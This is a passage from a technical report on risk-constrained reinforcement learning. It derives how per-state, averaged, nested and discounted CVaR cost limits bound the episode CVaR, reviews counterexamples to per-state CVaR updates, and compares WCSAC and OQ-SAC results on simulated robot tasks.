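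The tail of the discounted cost differs from the tail of the undiscounted episode cost, and converting to d_γ does not make them equal. Separately, a search limited to memoryless policies can miss the best policy even with a perfect estimate of CVaR(C), as in the earlier junction example.

### How much depends on the normal curve

A footnote in the OffTRC paper shows how much the method relies on assuming that costs are normal. To get fewer than 25 violations in 1,000 steps with 95% probability, Kim and Oh advise setting the limit to 0.025 per step and choosing α so that k equals the standard normal distribution's 95th percentile, 1.645. This gives α ≈ 0.125, the value in their experiments. If costs are normal, a CVaR limit at a tail mass of 0.125 is therefore equivalent to the same limit on the 95th percentile of cost.

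For other shapes the guarantee is much weaker. Cantelli's inequality says that, whatever the distribution, the probability of a cost at least t standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + t²). At t = 1.645 this is 27%, not 5%. Likewise, the highest CVaR that a given mean and standard deviation allow is

m + σ · √((1 − α)/α)

where σ is the standard deviation. At α = 0.1 the multiplier is 3, compared with 1.75 for a normal curve. The policy that costs 100 in a tenth of episodes reaches this maximum exactly, since 10 + 3 × 30 = 100.

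*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) introduces Canary, a trust-region method based on this inequality. Canary doesn't assume a normal distribution, as WCSAC does, or rely on estimates that depend on a handful of the worst trajectories. It also augments the state with the cost so far, y, to handle the second moment. A step that costs c raises the square of the total by c² + 2yc, so the second moment becomes an ordinary sum of step costs (ignoring discounting). The 2yc term is the interaction that TRC's update omits. Because the bound must hold for any distribution, the limit is stricter. A normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 has a CVaR of 18.8 at α = 0.1, but the distribution-free bound is 25, which uses up the whole budget.

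*BCPPO* (August 2026) presents a PPO method that avoids estimating the tail, arguing that sampled CVaR gradients can be noisy for small tails and that distributional critics add complexity. The method limits mean cost and adds a penalty where several cost critics disagree. The penalty uses a formula from option pricing for the expected amount above a reference level. In 175 runs, no competing method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR on any task. But critics can agree on the mean cost of a policy whose worst episodes have very high costs, and the paper warns that the penalty is not a tail probability and provides no safety guarantee.

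## What a bound at each state guarantees about the whole episode

Many algorithms presented as limiting episode CVaR instead limit another quantity, such as Γ at each state, the average of Γ over a replay buffer, or the tail of the discounted cost from the start. Even if the critic makes no errors and the trained policy satisfies the constraint in the code, the policy may still exceed the episode limit. The possible excess is derived below, assuming non-negative costs, α = 0.1, d = 25 and, at first, no discounting. Proofs and examples without a citation are original to this report and follow from the definitions.

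### One start state

If every episode begins in the same state, the CVaR of the cost from that state is the episode CVaR, provided that it is taken over both the choice of the first action and everything that follows. Soft actor-critic policies choose the first action at random, and each first action has its own Γ. A random first action therefore has the same effect as a random start state, so the results below for different start states also apply to different first actions.

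### Every start within the limit

Suppose Γ is at most 25 for every start state and every first action the policy may take. CVaR is never below VaR, so at most 10% of the episodes from any start cost more than 25. The same limit therefore applies to all episodes together, so P(C > d) ≤ α. The mean episode cost is also at most 25, because a mean never exceeds a CVaR. Both results hold for any mixture of starts, including mixtures that did not occur in training.

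Very high costs must also be rare. From any one starting state, the worst tenth of episodes adds at most 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 to the mean cost. For any x above 25, all episodes that cost x or more belong to that tenth, so their probability is at most 2.5/x. For example, at most 1% of episodes can cost 250 or more, and at most 0.25% can cost 1,000 or more.

The limit on CVaR itself does not carry over to the episode. Suppose that half of the layouts in a navigation task cost 1,000 with probability 0.0025 and otherwise nothing, while the other half always cost 25. Every layout has a CVaR of exactly 25. Among all episodes, 0.125% cost 1,000 and 50% cost 25, so the episode CVaR is

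(0.00125 × 1,000 + 0.09875 × 25) / 0.1 ≈ 37.2

In a layout with rare crashes, most of the worst tenth of episodes have zero cost, which brings the average cost of that tenth down to 25. Pooling the layouts replaces these zero-cost episodes in the tail with episodes that have a cost of 25.

A lemma in Tselishchev's *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (2019) leads to an exact limit on this effect. (Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR.) The lemma splits the worst fraction α of all episodes by where they started. This tail contains the worst fraction αⱼ of the episodes from start j, and these fractions average to α when weighted by how often each start occurs.

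If αⱼ is at most α, those episodes add at most αd to the mean cost from start j, because the start's whole worst tenth adds no more than that. If αⱼ is larger than α, their average cost is at most d, so they add at most αⱼd. Either way, the contribution is at most d times the larger of α and αⱼ. The average of these contributions is highest when a fraction α of starts has all its episodes in the tail and the other starts have almost none there. It then equals αd + (1 − α)αd. Dividing by α gives

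CVaR(C) < (2 − α) d = 47.5

A policy can come close to 47.5. If 10% of layouts always cost 25 and the other 90% cost 1,000 with probability 0.0025 and 0 otherwise, the episode CVaR is 46.9. Rarer, higher-cost crashes bring it closer to 47.5. A designer could guarantee an episode CVaR of at most 25 for every mixture of starts by lowering the limit at each start to 25/1.9, or about 13.2, but this would rule out many policies whose episode CVaR is already acceptable.

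### Every visited state within the limit

WCSAC's safety definition requires Γ ≤ d at every step, which rules out the layouts with crashes. Yang and colleagues define the cost as a function of the current state and action, so a crash that costs 1,000 must happen at some state and action where Γ is at least 1,000, however unlikely the agent is to get there.

Under that definition of cost, the bound at every state makes the tail of the episode cost shrink geometrically:

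P(C > kd) ≤ αᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The case k = 1 is the percentile guarantee. For k = 2, at most 10% of episodes have a running cost that passes 25. In these episodes, the cost before the step that passes 25 is at most 25. From the state and action at that step, the remaining cost, including the step's own, exceeds 25 with probability at most 10%. The total can exceed 50 only if this remaining cost exceeds 25, so at most 10% of that 10%, or 1% of all episodes, cost more than 50. By the same argument, at most 0.1% cost more than 75.

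Although Γ ignores past cost, a bound on it at every state still limits how often an episode can cost several times its budget. A bound on episode CVaR alone gives a weaker limit, allowing 5% of episodes to cost 50 and 1% to cost 250.

If the cost of a step also depends on chance, the step that takes the running cost past 25 can overshoot by any amount, and the argument fails. When each violation adds one unit of cost, the overshoot is at most 1, and the thresholds for 10%, 1% and 0.1% become 25, 51 and 77.

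Even keeping Γ at or below 25 in every state doesn't guarantee an episode CVaR of at most 25 when the starting layout varies. Suppose half of the layouts always cost 25 in a single step. The other half cost 10 at the first step and, with probability 0.06, another 25 at the next. In those layouts, Γ is 10 + 0.06 × 25/0.1 = 25 at the start and never exceeds 25 later. Overall, 3% of episodes cost 35 and 50% cost 25, so the episode CVaR is (0.03 × 35 + 0.07 × 25)/0.1 = 28.

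### The average over start states

A limit on the average of Γ over start states is much weaker, because this average can never exceed the episode CVaR, as the comparison between TRC and WCSAC showed:

CVaR(C) ≥ E[Γ(s₀,a₀)]

Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove the general property that CVaR is concave in the probability distribution. This is easy to confuse with the better-known fact that CVaR is convex in the costs. Suppose X and Y are random costs. If every episode incurs half of X plus half of Y, the CVaR is at most the average of the two separate CVaRs, because high values of X and Y may not coincide. If a coin flip decides whether each episode incurs all of X or all of Y, the CVaR is at least that average. Tselishchev combines the two results into what he calls a principle of diversification. A random start state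 is like the coin flip, because each episode takes place in a single layout.

The inequality changes direction when high values are good, which makes the terminology more confusing. In a lemma about returns, *RACER* (2024), a paper on fast driving with reinforcement learning, describes CVaR as convex under mixing. It uses "CVaR gap" for the difference between the average of the separate CVaRs and the CVaR of the mixture. For random mixtures of normal distributions, the gap correlated very strongly with the earth mover's distance between tails, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one tail into another.

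Tselishchev notes that the gap vanishes if all the distributions in the mixture have the same VaR. Suppose half of the layouts cost 1,000 with probability 0.0025, the other half cost 50 with probability 0.05, and episodes otherwise cost nothing. Both kinds of layout have a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 25, and the episode CVaR is also 25, even though the crashes differ in frequency and severity. The average over starts is therefore accurate when violations occur in less than a tenth of the episodes from every start. It is inaccurate when some starts are routinely costly and others are not.

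If the average of Γ over starts is at most 25, the mean episode cost is at most 25 too. The worst tenth of episodes cannot add more to the mean than all episodes do, so

CVaR(C) ≤ E[C]/α ≤ d/α = 250

The constraint doesn't give a tighter limit on episode CVaR. If 10% of layouts always have an episode cost of 250 and the rest have zero cost, the average Γ is 25 and the episode CVaR is 250. The percentile guarantee also fails. If 96% of layouts always have an episode cost of 26 and the rest have zero cost, the average Γ is 24.96, but 96% of episodes are over budget.

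A few dangerous starts can greatly affect the episode tail. Shapiro and Li show that adding an arbitrarily small probability of a bad enough outcome can raise a distribution's CVaR by any amount. Suppose that 1% of layouts always cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. The average Γ is 10, while the episode CVaR is 100. A sample of 20 random layouts would contain no dangerous ones about 82% of the time, and both estimates would then be zero.

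### The average over all visited states

WCSAC adjusts its multiplier using an average over stored states, most of which come from the middle or end of an episode. Keeping this average below a limit does not guarantee that even the mean episode cost stays below it. Suppose a robot incurs one unit of cost at each of the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode and none after that. The remaining cost is 100 at the first step, 99 at the second and so on, down to 1 at the hundredth. These values add up to 5,050, so the average over all 1,000 steps is 5.05. The robot therefore satisfies any limit of at least 5.05, although every episode has a total cost of 100.

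This example has no randomness, so CVaR does not cause the failure. The failure occurs because each cost counts once for every state visited up to and including the step where it occurs. A cost at the last step counts 1,000 times, while a cost at the first step counts only once. A cost of 25,000 at the first step of every episode would therefore satisfy the limit. This is also the highest mean episode cost that the limit allows, because start states make up one thousandth of all visited states and their average Γ can be at most 1,000 × 25.

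The average of Γ is more useful for detecting violations of the episode limit. If all episodes have the same length, the average of Γ over the states at any given step is at most the CVaR of the total cost from that step onward, by concavity. That CVaR cannot exceed the episode CVaR, since earlier costs are non-negative. Averaging over the steps preserves the inequality. So if the average over the current policy's states exceeds 25, the episode CVaR also exceeds 25, and raising λ, as WCSAC does, is correct. An average below 25 is no evidence that the episode meets its limit. Averaging over a replay buffer makes detection less reliable, because many of the buffer's states come from older policies.

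### Nested CVaR

In *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011) compare risk measures of total cost with measures that compound risk step by step. Managers they spoke to felt compounding would be too conservative. Like Lim and Malik, Iancu and colleagues show that nested CVaR can be higher or lower than the static value.

The nested value can be lower than the episode CVaR, as in the layouts with rare crashes. Suppose every episode begins in the same state and the first step leads to one of the layouts at random. The nested recursion assigns 25 to every layout, and the CVaR of a constant is that constant, so the nested value at the start is also 25, while the episode CVaR is 37.2. In the earlier two-step example, the nested value was higher, at 20 compared with an episode CVaR of 11.

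Iancu and colleagues show that replacing the risk measure with an average at one stage always gives a lower bound on episode CVaR. One such bound is the average over starts of the CVaR at each start, which agrees with the concavity result. Another is found by sorting the starts by mean cost and averaging the worst tenth. The highest CVaR at any start is not an upper bound, as the example with rare crashes shows. Taking the highest possible cost at each start and then the CVaR across starts does give an upper bound, but in that example it would be 1,000, which is of little practical use.

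A much better upper bound of this form is hard to find. Iancu and colleagues give a general condition under which a two-stage measure always bounds the static one from above. For CVaR at α = 0.1, if no single first-stage branch has a probability above 0.9, their condition requires the second stage to use the highest possible cost in every branch. Any milder measure would assign some rare, high cost a value below its full amount. If every other branch costs exactly that lower value, the two-stage measure omits the rare cost's contribution to the episode tail.

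Changing α from step to step cannot, in general, make the nested value equal the episode CVaR. Shapiro and Li cite earlier results showing that only the expectation and the worst case can be written as a composition of coherent measures that are law-invariant at each step.

If exact equality is impossible, a conversion factor might still help. Iancu and colleagues derive formulas for the smallest factors that relate two such measures for non-negative costs. Calculating the factors is computationally intractable in general, but CVaR is among the easier cases. Working through the formulas for two random stages at the same α gives

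CVaR(C) ≤ (2 − α) N₀ and N₀ ≤ CVaR(C)/α

where N₀ is the nested CVaR at the start. A nested limit of 25 therefore allows an episode CVaR of up to 47.5, and an episode CVaR of 25 can go with a nested value of up to 250. Iancu and colleagues compare such scaling to banking regulation, which required banks to multiply their 10-day VaR by 3 when calculating their minimum capital.

With more stages, a nested limit of 25 still keeps the mean at or below 25 and the episode CVaR at or below 250. The percentile guarantee becomes weaker at every random stage:

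P(C > d) ≤ 1 − (1 − α)ᵀ

where T is the number of stages. At each stage, the immediate cost plus the next nested value exceeds the current nested value with probability at most α, because VaR is never above CVaR. If this happens at no stage, the cost so far plus the nested value of the rest never rises, so the episode costs at most N₀. The probability of such an episode is at least (1 − α)ᵀ.

With two stages, the limit on the probability of a cost above 25 is 19% rather than 10%. Suppose the first stage leads to branch A with probability 0.09 and to branch B otherwise. Branch A always costs 26, and branch B costs 26 with probability 0.0615 and nothing otherwise. The nested CVaR of branch B is 15.99, so the value at the start is (0.09 × 26 + 0.01 × 15.99)/0.1, or just under 25. But the probability of a cost above 25 is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.0615, about 14.6%. If the high cost is only slightly above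 25 instead of 26, the probabilities 0.09 and 0.0615 can both be raised toward 0.1 while the value at the start stays below 25, and the probability of a cost above 25 can approach 19%.

The limit is 65% for ten stages and almost 100% for 1,000. When costs are independent from step to step, however, the nested CVaR tends to lie far above the episode CVaR, so a policy that meets the nested limit is normally well within budget. The guarantee is weak because it must also cover tasks in which an early event, such as the random choice of a layout, determines how dangerous the rest of the episode will be.

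### Discounted limits

The critics in WCSAC discount future costs, so the algorithm converts the budget of 25 to a discounted limit of about 2.5 when γ = 0.99 and episodes last 1,000 steps. In the 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues call this limit a "reverse-discounted approximation" of the real one. The approximation is exact for a policy that incurs 0.025 units of cost at every step. How well it works for other policies depends on where the algorithm applies the limit.

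A limit at the start barely registers late costs. Suppose a robot incurs one unit of cost at each of 100 steps, beginning at step 500. Its discounted cost from the start is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01 ≈ 0.42

which is far below 2.5, although the episode costs 100. The robot could even incur a cost at every one of the last 630 steps and stay within the limit. The same limit is too strict early on. One unit of cost at each of the first 25 steps uses exactly the real budget, but the discounted total is about 22. This weakness affects any method that constrains only the discounted tail from the start, however accurately it estimates that tail.

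A limit at every state does register the late costs. At step 500, the discounted remaining cost of the same robot is about 63, and it already exceeds 2.5 more than 300 steps earlier. The limit also implies a bound on the undiscounted episode. Let Gₜ be the discounted cost from step t onward. Since cₜ = Gₜ − γGₜ₊₁, adding up the costs of a T-step episode gives

C = G₀ + (1 − γ)(G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₜ₋ₗₐₛₜ)

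where the last term is the discounted cost from the final step. With 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the weights on all the G terms add up to 1 + 0.01 × 999 = 10.99. If Γ, calculated with discounting, is at most 2.5 at every visited state and action, each G has a mean of at most 2.5. The mean episode cost is therefore at most 27.5, only slightly above the real budget.

The tail takes one more step. At any given time, the agent may be in many different states, each with a discounted CVaR of at most 2.5. By the earlier result for mixtures, the CVaR of Gₜ over all episodes is below 1.9 × 2.5 = 4.75. CVaR is subadditive, meaning that the CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs, so

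CVaR(C) ≤ 10.99 × 4.75 ≈ 52.2

At most 10% of episodes can have an undiscounted cost above 52.2. This limit is about twice the budget of 25, but a constraint at the start state alone cannot provide one. The same guarantee does not hold at 25, because a policy that incurs a cost of 0.025 at every step except the last, and 2.5 at the last, satisfies the constraint at every state and always has a total cost of about 27.5.

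Averaging over visited states removes this protection, though discounting makes the average less misleading than before. The robot that incurs one unit of cost at each of the first 100 steps has an average discounted remaining cost of 3.7, which exceeds the converted limit. If it incurs costs at only the first 79 steps, the average is just under 2.5 and the constraint holds, although the episode's total cost is more than three times the budget. Yang and colleagues observe that agents often incur no costs early in an episode. This failure matters less in such tasks, but the average can still hide differences between starts.

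The table gives the limits that follow from each constraint for α = 0.1 and d = 25. The discounted rows use γ = 0.99, and both they and the average over visited states assume 1,000-step episodes.

| Constraint | Mean episode cost | Probability of a cost above 25 | Episode CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode CVaR ≤ 25 | ≤ 25 | ≤ 10% | ≤ 25 |
| Γ ≤ 25 at every start state and first action | ≤ 25 | ≤ 10% | < 47.5 |
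| Γ ≤ 25 at every visited state and action | ≤ 25 | ≤ 10%, and ≤ 1% above 50 if state and action determine each cost | < 47.5 |
| Average Γ over start states ≤ 25 | ≤ 25 | No useful limit | ≤ 250 |
| Average Γ over all visited states ≤ 25 | ≤ 25,000 | No limit | No useful limit |
| Nested CVaR ≤ 25, two random stages | ≤ 25 | ≤ 19% | ≤ 47.5 |
| Nested CVaR ≤ 25, T random stages | ≤ 25 | ≤ 1 − 0.9ᵀ | ≤ 250 |
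| Discounted CVaR from the start ≤ 2.5 | No useful limit | No limit | No useful limit |
| Discounted Γ ≤ 2.5 at every visited state and action | ≤ 27.5 | No limit, but ≤ 10% above 52.2 | ≤ 52.2 |

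## Whether per-state CVaR updates lower the CVaR of the episode

The limits in the table apply to a trained policy. Its distribution of episode costs is fixed, so the CVaR of those costs is either within the budget or not. Time consistency doesn't affect this, because the algorithm is no longer choosing between plans. It matters during training, when the algorithm has to find a policy that meets the limit and still earns a high reward. Meeting the limit isn't enough, because a robot could meet a limit on collisions by never moving. Test episodes can show that a policy meets the limit, but not whether training missed a better one.

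An update based on per-state CVaR can therefore leave the episode CVaR over budget, or lower it while giving up more reward than necessary. Both failures depend on how the update scores actions.

### One threshold per episode or a new one at every state

Suppose an episode has already cost y when the agent reaches state s and takes action a. Let Z(s,a) be the remaining cost, without discounting, and let ν be the episode's threshold in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The total cost is y + Z(s,a), so its excess over the threshold is

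(C − ν)⁺ = (y + Z(s,a) − ν)⁺ = (Z(s,a) − (ν − y))⁺

With ν fixed, an action's score under the episode criterion is the expected value of the right-hand side. The same ν applies throughout the episode, and only the amount left, ν − y, changes. In Tamar, Glassner and Mannor's sampled gradient, an action's average weight is the same expected excess divided by α.

A per-state update instead scores the action by

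Γ(s,a) = min over u of { u + E[(Z(s,a) − u)⁺] / α }

The best u is the VaR of Z(s,a), so each state and action has its own threshold, and y does not appear. The shortcut in the junction example therefore has the same Γ for both robots, although its expected excess differs between them.

Γ is the wrong score even for a policy network that sees only s and so cannot respond to y. The correct update averages the expected excess over the costs that episodes have accumulated when they reach s.

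The two scores rank actions the same way in some cases. At α = 1, both reduce to the average remaining cost. They also agree if every episode reaches s with the same cost so far, as at the first decision from a single start state, because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the ranking. They agree too if one action has the lower expected excess at every possible threshold, for example because it never costs more than the alternative.

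### Lim and Malik's counterexample

Dabney and colleagues, who introduced implicit quantile networks in 2018, proposed choosing, at each state, the action with the best CVaR of future return. Lim and Malik use small decision problems to prove that this rule can miss both the static and the dynamic optimum (their Proposition 1). Their example for static CVaR appears below, with rewards converted to costs and specific numbers filled in.

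Let α = 0.1. An episode ends without cost with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent reaches state X. There it can either accept a certain cost of 9.9 or gamble, which costs 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise.

At X, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes all cost 10, so its Γ is 10. The per-state rule chooses the certain cost because its Γ is lower, at 9.9. As a result, 20% of all episodes cost 9.9, so the episode CVaR is 9.9. If the agent always gambled at X, only 4% of episodes would cost 10, and the episode CVaR would be 0.04 × 10/0.1 = 4. With a budget of 5, the apparently cautious action therefore breaks a limit that the gamble would meet.

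The difference comes from the threshold ν, which is 0 when the agent always gambles because more than 90% of episodes then have zero cost. Relative to this threshold, the gamble at X has an expected excess of 2, while the certain cost has an excess of 9.9. The per-state rule is based only on the worst tenth of outcomes at X, although these make up just a fiftieth of all episodes.

Nested CVaR also favours the certain cost in this problem, so Lim and Malik need a second example to show that the per-state rule can miss the dynamic optimum. The second example moves the choice to the start of the episode, where the agent can either accept a certain cost of 9.9 or risk reaching X, where it must gamble. The nested value of the risky option is 10, so the dynamic optimum is the certain cost. But an ordinary distributional critic passes whole distributions backwards and computes a CVaR of 4 for the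 risky option, so the per-state rule chooses it.

### From maximising return to limiting cost

Lim and Malik study a greedy agent whose only objective is CVaR. WCSAC and its successors differ from this agent. Their critics evaluate the current policy, and the distributional backup for a fixed policy converges to the correct distribution. Their policies change gradually, are stochastic and are also trained to maximize reward. The proposition therefore does not prove that these algorithms fail to converge. A constrained method also does not have to find the policy with the lowest CVaR, only one that stays within the budget.

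The wrong score carries over to the policy because the policy loss contains λΓ(s,a). At X, the penalty is 10λ for the gamble and 9.9λ for the certain cost. Suppose training starts from a policy that always gambles and has an episode CVaR of 4. If the two actions earn the same reward, each update that reduces the penalty makes the certain cost more likely, and the episode CVaR rises to about 9.9 even with a perfectly accurate critic.

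If the policy is within budget and λ has fallen to zero, the penalty has no effect. If λ is positive, the penalty may discourage the wrong actions, and the policy then either stays over budget or loses reward it could have kept.

### Tracking the threshold

Lim and Malik's repair keeps the critic's usual output but uses it to calculate a different quantity for choosing actions. In terms of costs, the agent chooses its first action by CVaR and sets the threshold to the VaR of that action's predicted cost. After each step, it updates the threshold as in Bäuerle and Ott's construction and chooses the action with the lowest expected excess over the updated threshold. If the critic predicts 100 quantiles, the algorithm calculates this expected excess by subtracting the threshold from each quantile, replacing negative results with zero and averaging.

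Training uses the same rule. The replay buffer stores the current threshold with each transition, and the critic's target uses the next action with the lowest expected excess over the updated threshold.

The critic still does not take the threshold as an input. It stores one distribution for each state and action, so it cannot represent future behavior that depends on what has happened so far. The theory therefore assumes a unique optimal policy that is memoryless. Lim and Malik prove that their rule follows this policy when given the correct distributions for it and, under a further condition, that these distributions are a fixed point of the new backup. They leave open whether training reaches this fixed point, though it did on simple problems with known answers, including some where the best policy was not stationary.

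A fixed point need not be a good policy, as the example with state X shows. Suppose the critic has learned the policy that always accepts the certain cost. The VaR of its episode cost is 9.9, so the agent arrives at X with a threshold of 9.9. The gamble can exceed this threshold by 0.1, with an expected excess of 0.02, while the certain cost never exceeds it. The repaired rule therefore keeps the worse policy. Following the gradient of the true episode CVaR would not leave this policy either, because a small shift towards gambling raises the CVaR slightly before a large shift lowers it. Tracking the threshold corrects the score for a given ν, but the algorithm still has to find a good ν.

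Old data cause a further difficulty because each threshold in the replay buffer comes from the policy in use when it was stored. Lim and Malik identify reusing these thresholds after the policy has changed as an open problem.

### Three decisions, options and Asterix

Lim and Malik first test the repair on three decisions in a row. Each time, the agent chooses between a reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 and a safer one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. They report that always taking the riskier reward is the best fixed plan for α above about 0.63, and always taking the safer one is best below about 0.62. At the last decision, however, the per-state rule switches to the safer reward as soon as α falls below about 0.83. (The formula for normal distributions gives about 0.65 and 0.81, which narrows the gap but does not close it.)

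The gap arises because independent rewards partly offset each other. Over three decisions, the spread of the total reward grows more slowly than its mean, so a risk that is too large for a single decision can be acceptable as part of the total. At α = 0.7, the best fixed plan takes the riskier reward all three times, while the per-state rule switches to the safer one at the end. The repaired algorithm had a better CVaR than the per-state rule at every level tested.

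In the second test, the agent has an option to sell a stock at a fixed price and decides each day, for up to 100 days, whether to exercise it. Lim and Malik fitted a price simulator to ten large US stocks over 2005–2015 and trained three policies for each stock and risk level. The repaired algorithm did better than the per-state rule on both simulated prices and real prices from 2016–2019, particularly at small α. The evidence from real prices is limited because each policy had only ten test episodes. At α = 0.2, the CVaR for one policy is the average of two episodes, although the reported results also average over policies and stocks.

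Lim and Malik trained agents on Asterix, an Atari game, for 30 million steps at α = 0.25 with three random seeds. Over 100 test games per seed, the repaired algorithm's returns were less spread out, and its CVaR was better overall. The per-state rule, which is meant to improve the CVaR, did worse than ordinary training on both the mean and the CVaR. They warn that longer training might change the outcome.

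### Choosing by the whole history

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism of a wider class of risk measures. It proves that repeated per-state updates are not guaranteed to find the best policy, or even to settle on a value, unless the risk measure is the mean or a linear function of it.

Their main example has two decisions and α = 0.1. At each decision, the agent can take a certain loss of 5 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. At the second decision, the gamble has a CVaR of −10, so the per-state rule takes the loss of 5. Given that choice, gambling at the first decision has a CVaR of −15 and taking the certain loss has a CVaR of −10, so the agent loses 5 twice. If it gambled both times, it would lose 20 in 1% of episodes and gain 90 in 18%, so its CVaR would be (0.01 × (−20)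 + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79.

The claim that the algorithm may never converge depends on ties. In the proof, two actions at the second decision both have a CVaR of −10, but one is a guaranteed loss and the other is the gamble. The value at the start is then −20 or 79, depending on which action the backup uses, so an algorithm that breaks ties at random may never converge. A fixed tie-breaking rule would stop the switching in this example, but the algorithm could still converge to the worse answer.

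Zhou and colleagues propose Trajectory Q-Learning (TQL), which scores an action by the CVaR of the whole episode's return, including reward already collected. One critic predicts the remaining return as usual. A second critic uses a recurrent network to summarise all the states and actions so far, and its target is the reward already collected plus the first critic's prediction. At the second decision in the example, the second critic gives the total return a CVaR of 79 for gambling twice and −15 for gambling once, so the agent gambles.

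However, the method works here only because the history leaves out the rewards the agent received. Suppose the agent knew that its first gamble had paid 100. A second gamble would bring the total to 200 or 90, with a CVaR of 90, while the certain loss would bring it to 95. If the first gamble had lost 10, the second gamble would have a CVaR of −20, and the certain loss would bring the total to −15. The agent would take the certain loss in both cases, just as under the per-state rule. A known past reward adds the same amount to every outcome, so it cannot change which action has the best CVaR.

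Random transitions cause the same problem, because the agent can tell from the state what has happened. In the example from Lim and Malik, an agent at X knows that it has arrived there, and TQL's score would again favour the certain cost of 9.9. Zhou and colleagues assume that actions have predictable effects on the state and that only rewards are random, which they acknowledge is a limitation. They prove that under this assumption no policy improvement step worsens the risk measure, but repeated value updates from an arbitrary starting point may not converge. Their objective also averages the CVaRs of separate start states, and for a cost this average can be lower than the episode CVaR when the start states differ. TQL therefore cannot readily replace the per-state penalty in robot tasks with random layouts.

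The experiments satisfy the assumption. In a small grid, some squares always give a reward of 20 and others give 100 with probability 0.75. The per-state method learned a route through the certain rewards, Lim and Malik's algorithm found a slightly better route, and TQL found the best one. Zhou and colleagues say Lim and Malik's algorithm fell short because it had to estimate the threshold from a learned distribution. They also added random penalties that depend on the action to Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. TQL clearly beat a per-state baseline when the penalties were large and did about as well when they were small. But TQL's network could use the last ten steps and the baseline's could not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the risk criterion.

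Moghimi and Ku accept the criticism and describe Lim and Malik's setting as a special case. In Moghimi and Ku's augmented-state method, the action rule for CVaR reduces to comparing shortfalls below a single remaining threshold, as in the algebra above. Researchers have paid less attention to what the per-state rule does learn. *What Distributional Reinforcement Learning is Learning?*, a workshop paper on financial AI, calls the resulting behaviour a mystery and studies it using a theory of how people gamble.

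### When a per-state penalty still works

The two scores also agree when costs are rare, which is the best argument for the per-state penalty. Suppose fewer than a fraction α of all episodes incur any cost. Then ν is 0 and the episode criterion includes every further unit of cost, so it ranks actions by their average remaining cost. If each action at s also leads to a cost with probability at most α, then Γ(s,a) is this average divided by α, and the per-state and episode updates push the policy in the same direction. The two updates differ at states such as X, which few episodes reach but where a cost is likely.

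A strong penalty can also lower the episode CVaR by pushing Γ close to zero at every start. The episode CVaR is at most the average of Γ over starts, divided by α, so it also falls close to zero. The policy must then avoid nearly all cost, which may require giving up much of its reward.

Some of Tetteh and Fleming's results fit the rare-cost case. Their controller, OQ-SAC, penalises the average of the highest four of 16 predicted cost quantiles at each state, with a fixed multiplier. It kept the episode CVaR within budget in every training run on three of four locomotion tasks. On two of those tasks they also tried averaging all 16 quantiles, which penalises plain average cost, and the episode CVaR again stayed within budget. The full controller's policies on those two tasks incurred almost no cost, so reducing the tail and reducing the average required much the same behaviour.

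*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* sets the multiplier from realised episode costs, which corrects the strength of the penalty. In the junction example, this can bring a randomised policy to the best result possible without memory, so the remaining loss comes from the missing memory input.

The multiplier λ cannot change which action has the higher Γ. Suppose the gamble at X earns one more unit of reward than the certain cost, and the budget is 5. The gamble's penalty is larger by 0.1λ, so (ignoring the bonus for randomness) the agent gambles while λ is below 10. The episode CVaR is then 4, and λ falls. But if violations early in training have pushed λ above 10, the agent chooses the certain cost, and its measured CVaR of 9.9 makes λ rise further. Each increase strengthens the agent's preference for the certain cost, which exceeds the budget. A penalty on average cost would avoid this problem,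 because the gamble costs only 2 on average.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Lim and Malik, and Zhou and colleagues, test agents that maximise a risk measure of reward, with no separate limit on cost. Tetteh and Fleming combined a per-state CVaR critic with a multiplier that follows realised episode CVaR. On navigation tasks with many hazards, tail cost stayed far over budget as reward collapsed. But the same multiplier also failed with a critic of average cost, so the per-state CVaR critic cannot be the only cause.

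## What the episode costs of trained policies show

Most of the evidence on whether the mismatch matters in practice comes from three papers that trained policies on per-state estimates of tail cost and then measured the CVaR of complete episodes. None of them varied only the risk quantity, so other differences between the methods may have affected their results.

### Running robots with a speed limit

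Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 test episodes for each trained policy, always using its mean action. They called a method safe on a task only if the episode CVaR at α = 0.1 was within the budget of 25 in every training run. Most results come from three training runs with different random seeds. In four of their tasks, a simulated robot learns to run without exceeding a speed threshold. The table gives averages over training runs.

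| Task | WCSAC return | WCSAC episode CVaR | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC episode CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 | 2,868 | 0 |
| Ant | −683 | 4.5 | 2,656 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 481 | 34.3 | 1,617 | 10.7 |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 179.8 | 877 | 1.0 |

WCSAC was safe on HalfCheetah and Ant. OQ-SAC was safe on every task except Walker2d, where one of its five runs had a CVaR of 28.3.

These figures don't show whether WCSAC can enforce a budget, because Tetteh and Fleming fixed its multiplier at 5, so the budget played no part in training. WCSAC's usual adaptive multiplier might have risen on Hopper, where the tail was far over budget. Tetteh and Fleming also fixed OQ-SAC's multiplier, but at 20 to 30 depending on the task, so predicted cost counted four to six times as much as in WCSAC. The two methods also differ in their critics, tail masses and exploration.

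On Ant, WCSAC stayed within budget but failed at the task. The failure may be specific to this implementation, since *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports a return of 2,846 for WCSAC on Ant, with a mean cost of 10.6. It doesn't report episode CVaR, which could be anywhere from 10.6 to 106 at α = 0.1 given that mean. On HalfCheetah it reports a mean cost of 0.00 for WCSAC, so the episode CVaR must also be close to zero, which agrees with Tetteh and Fleming's result.

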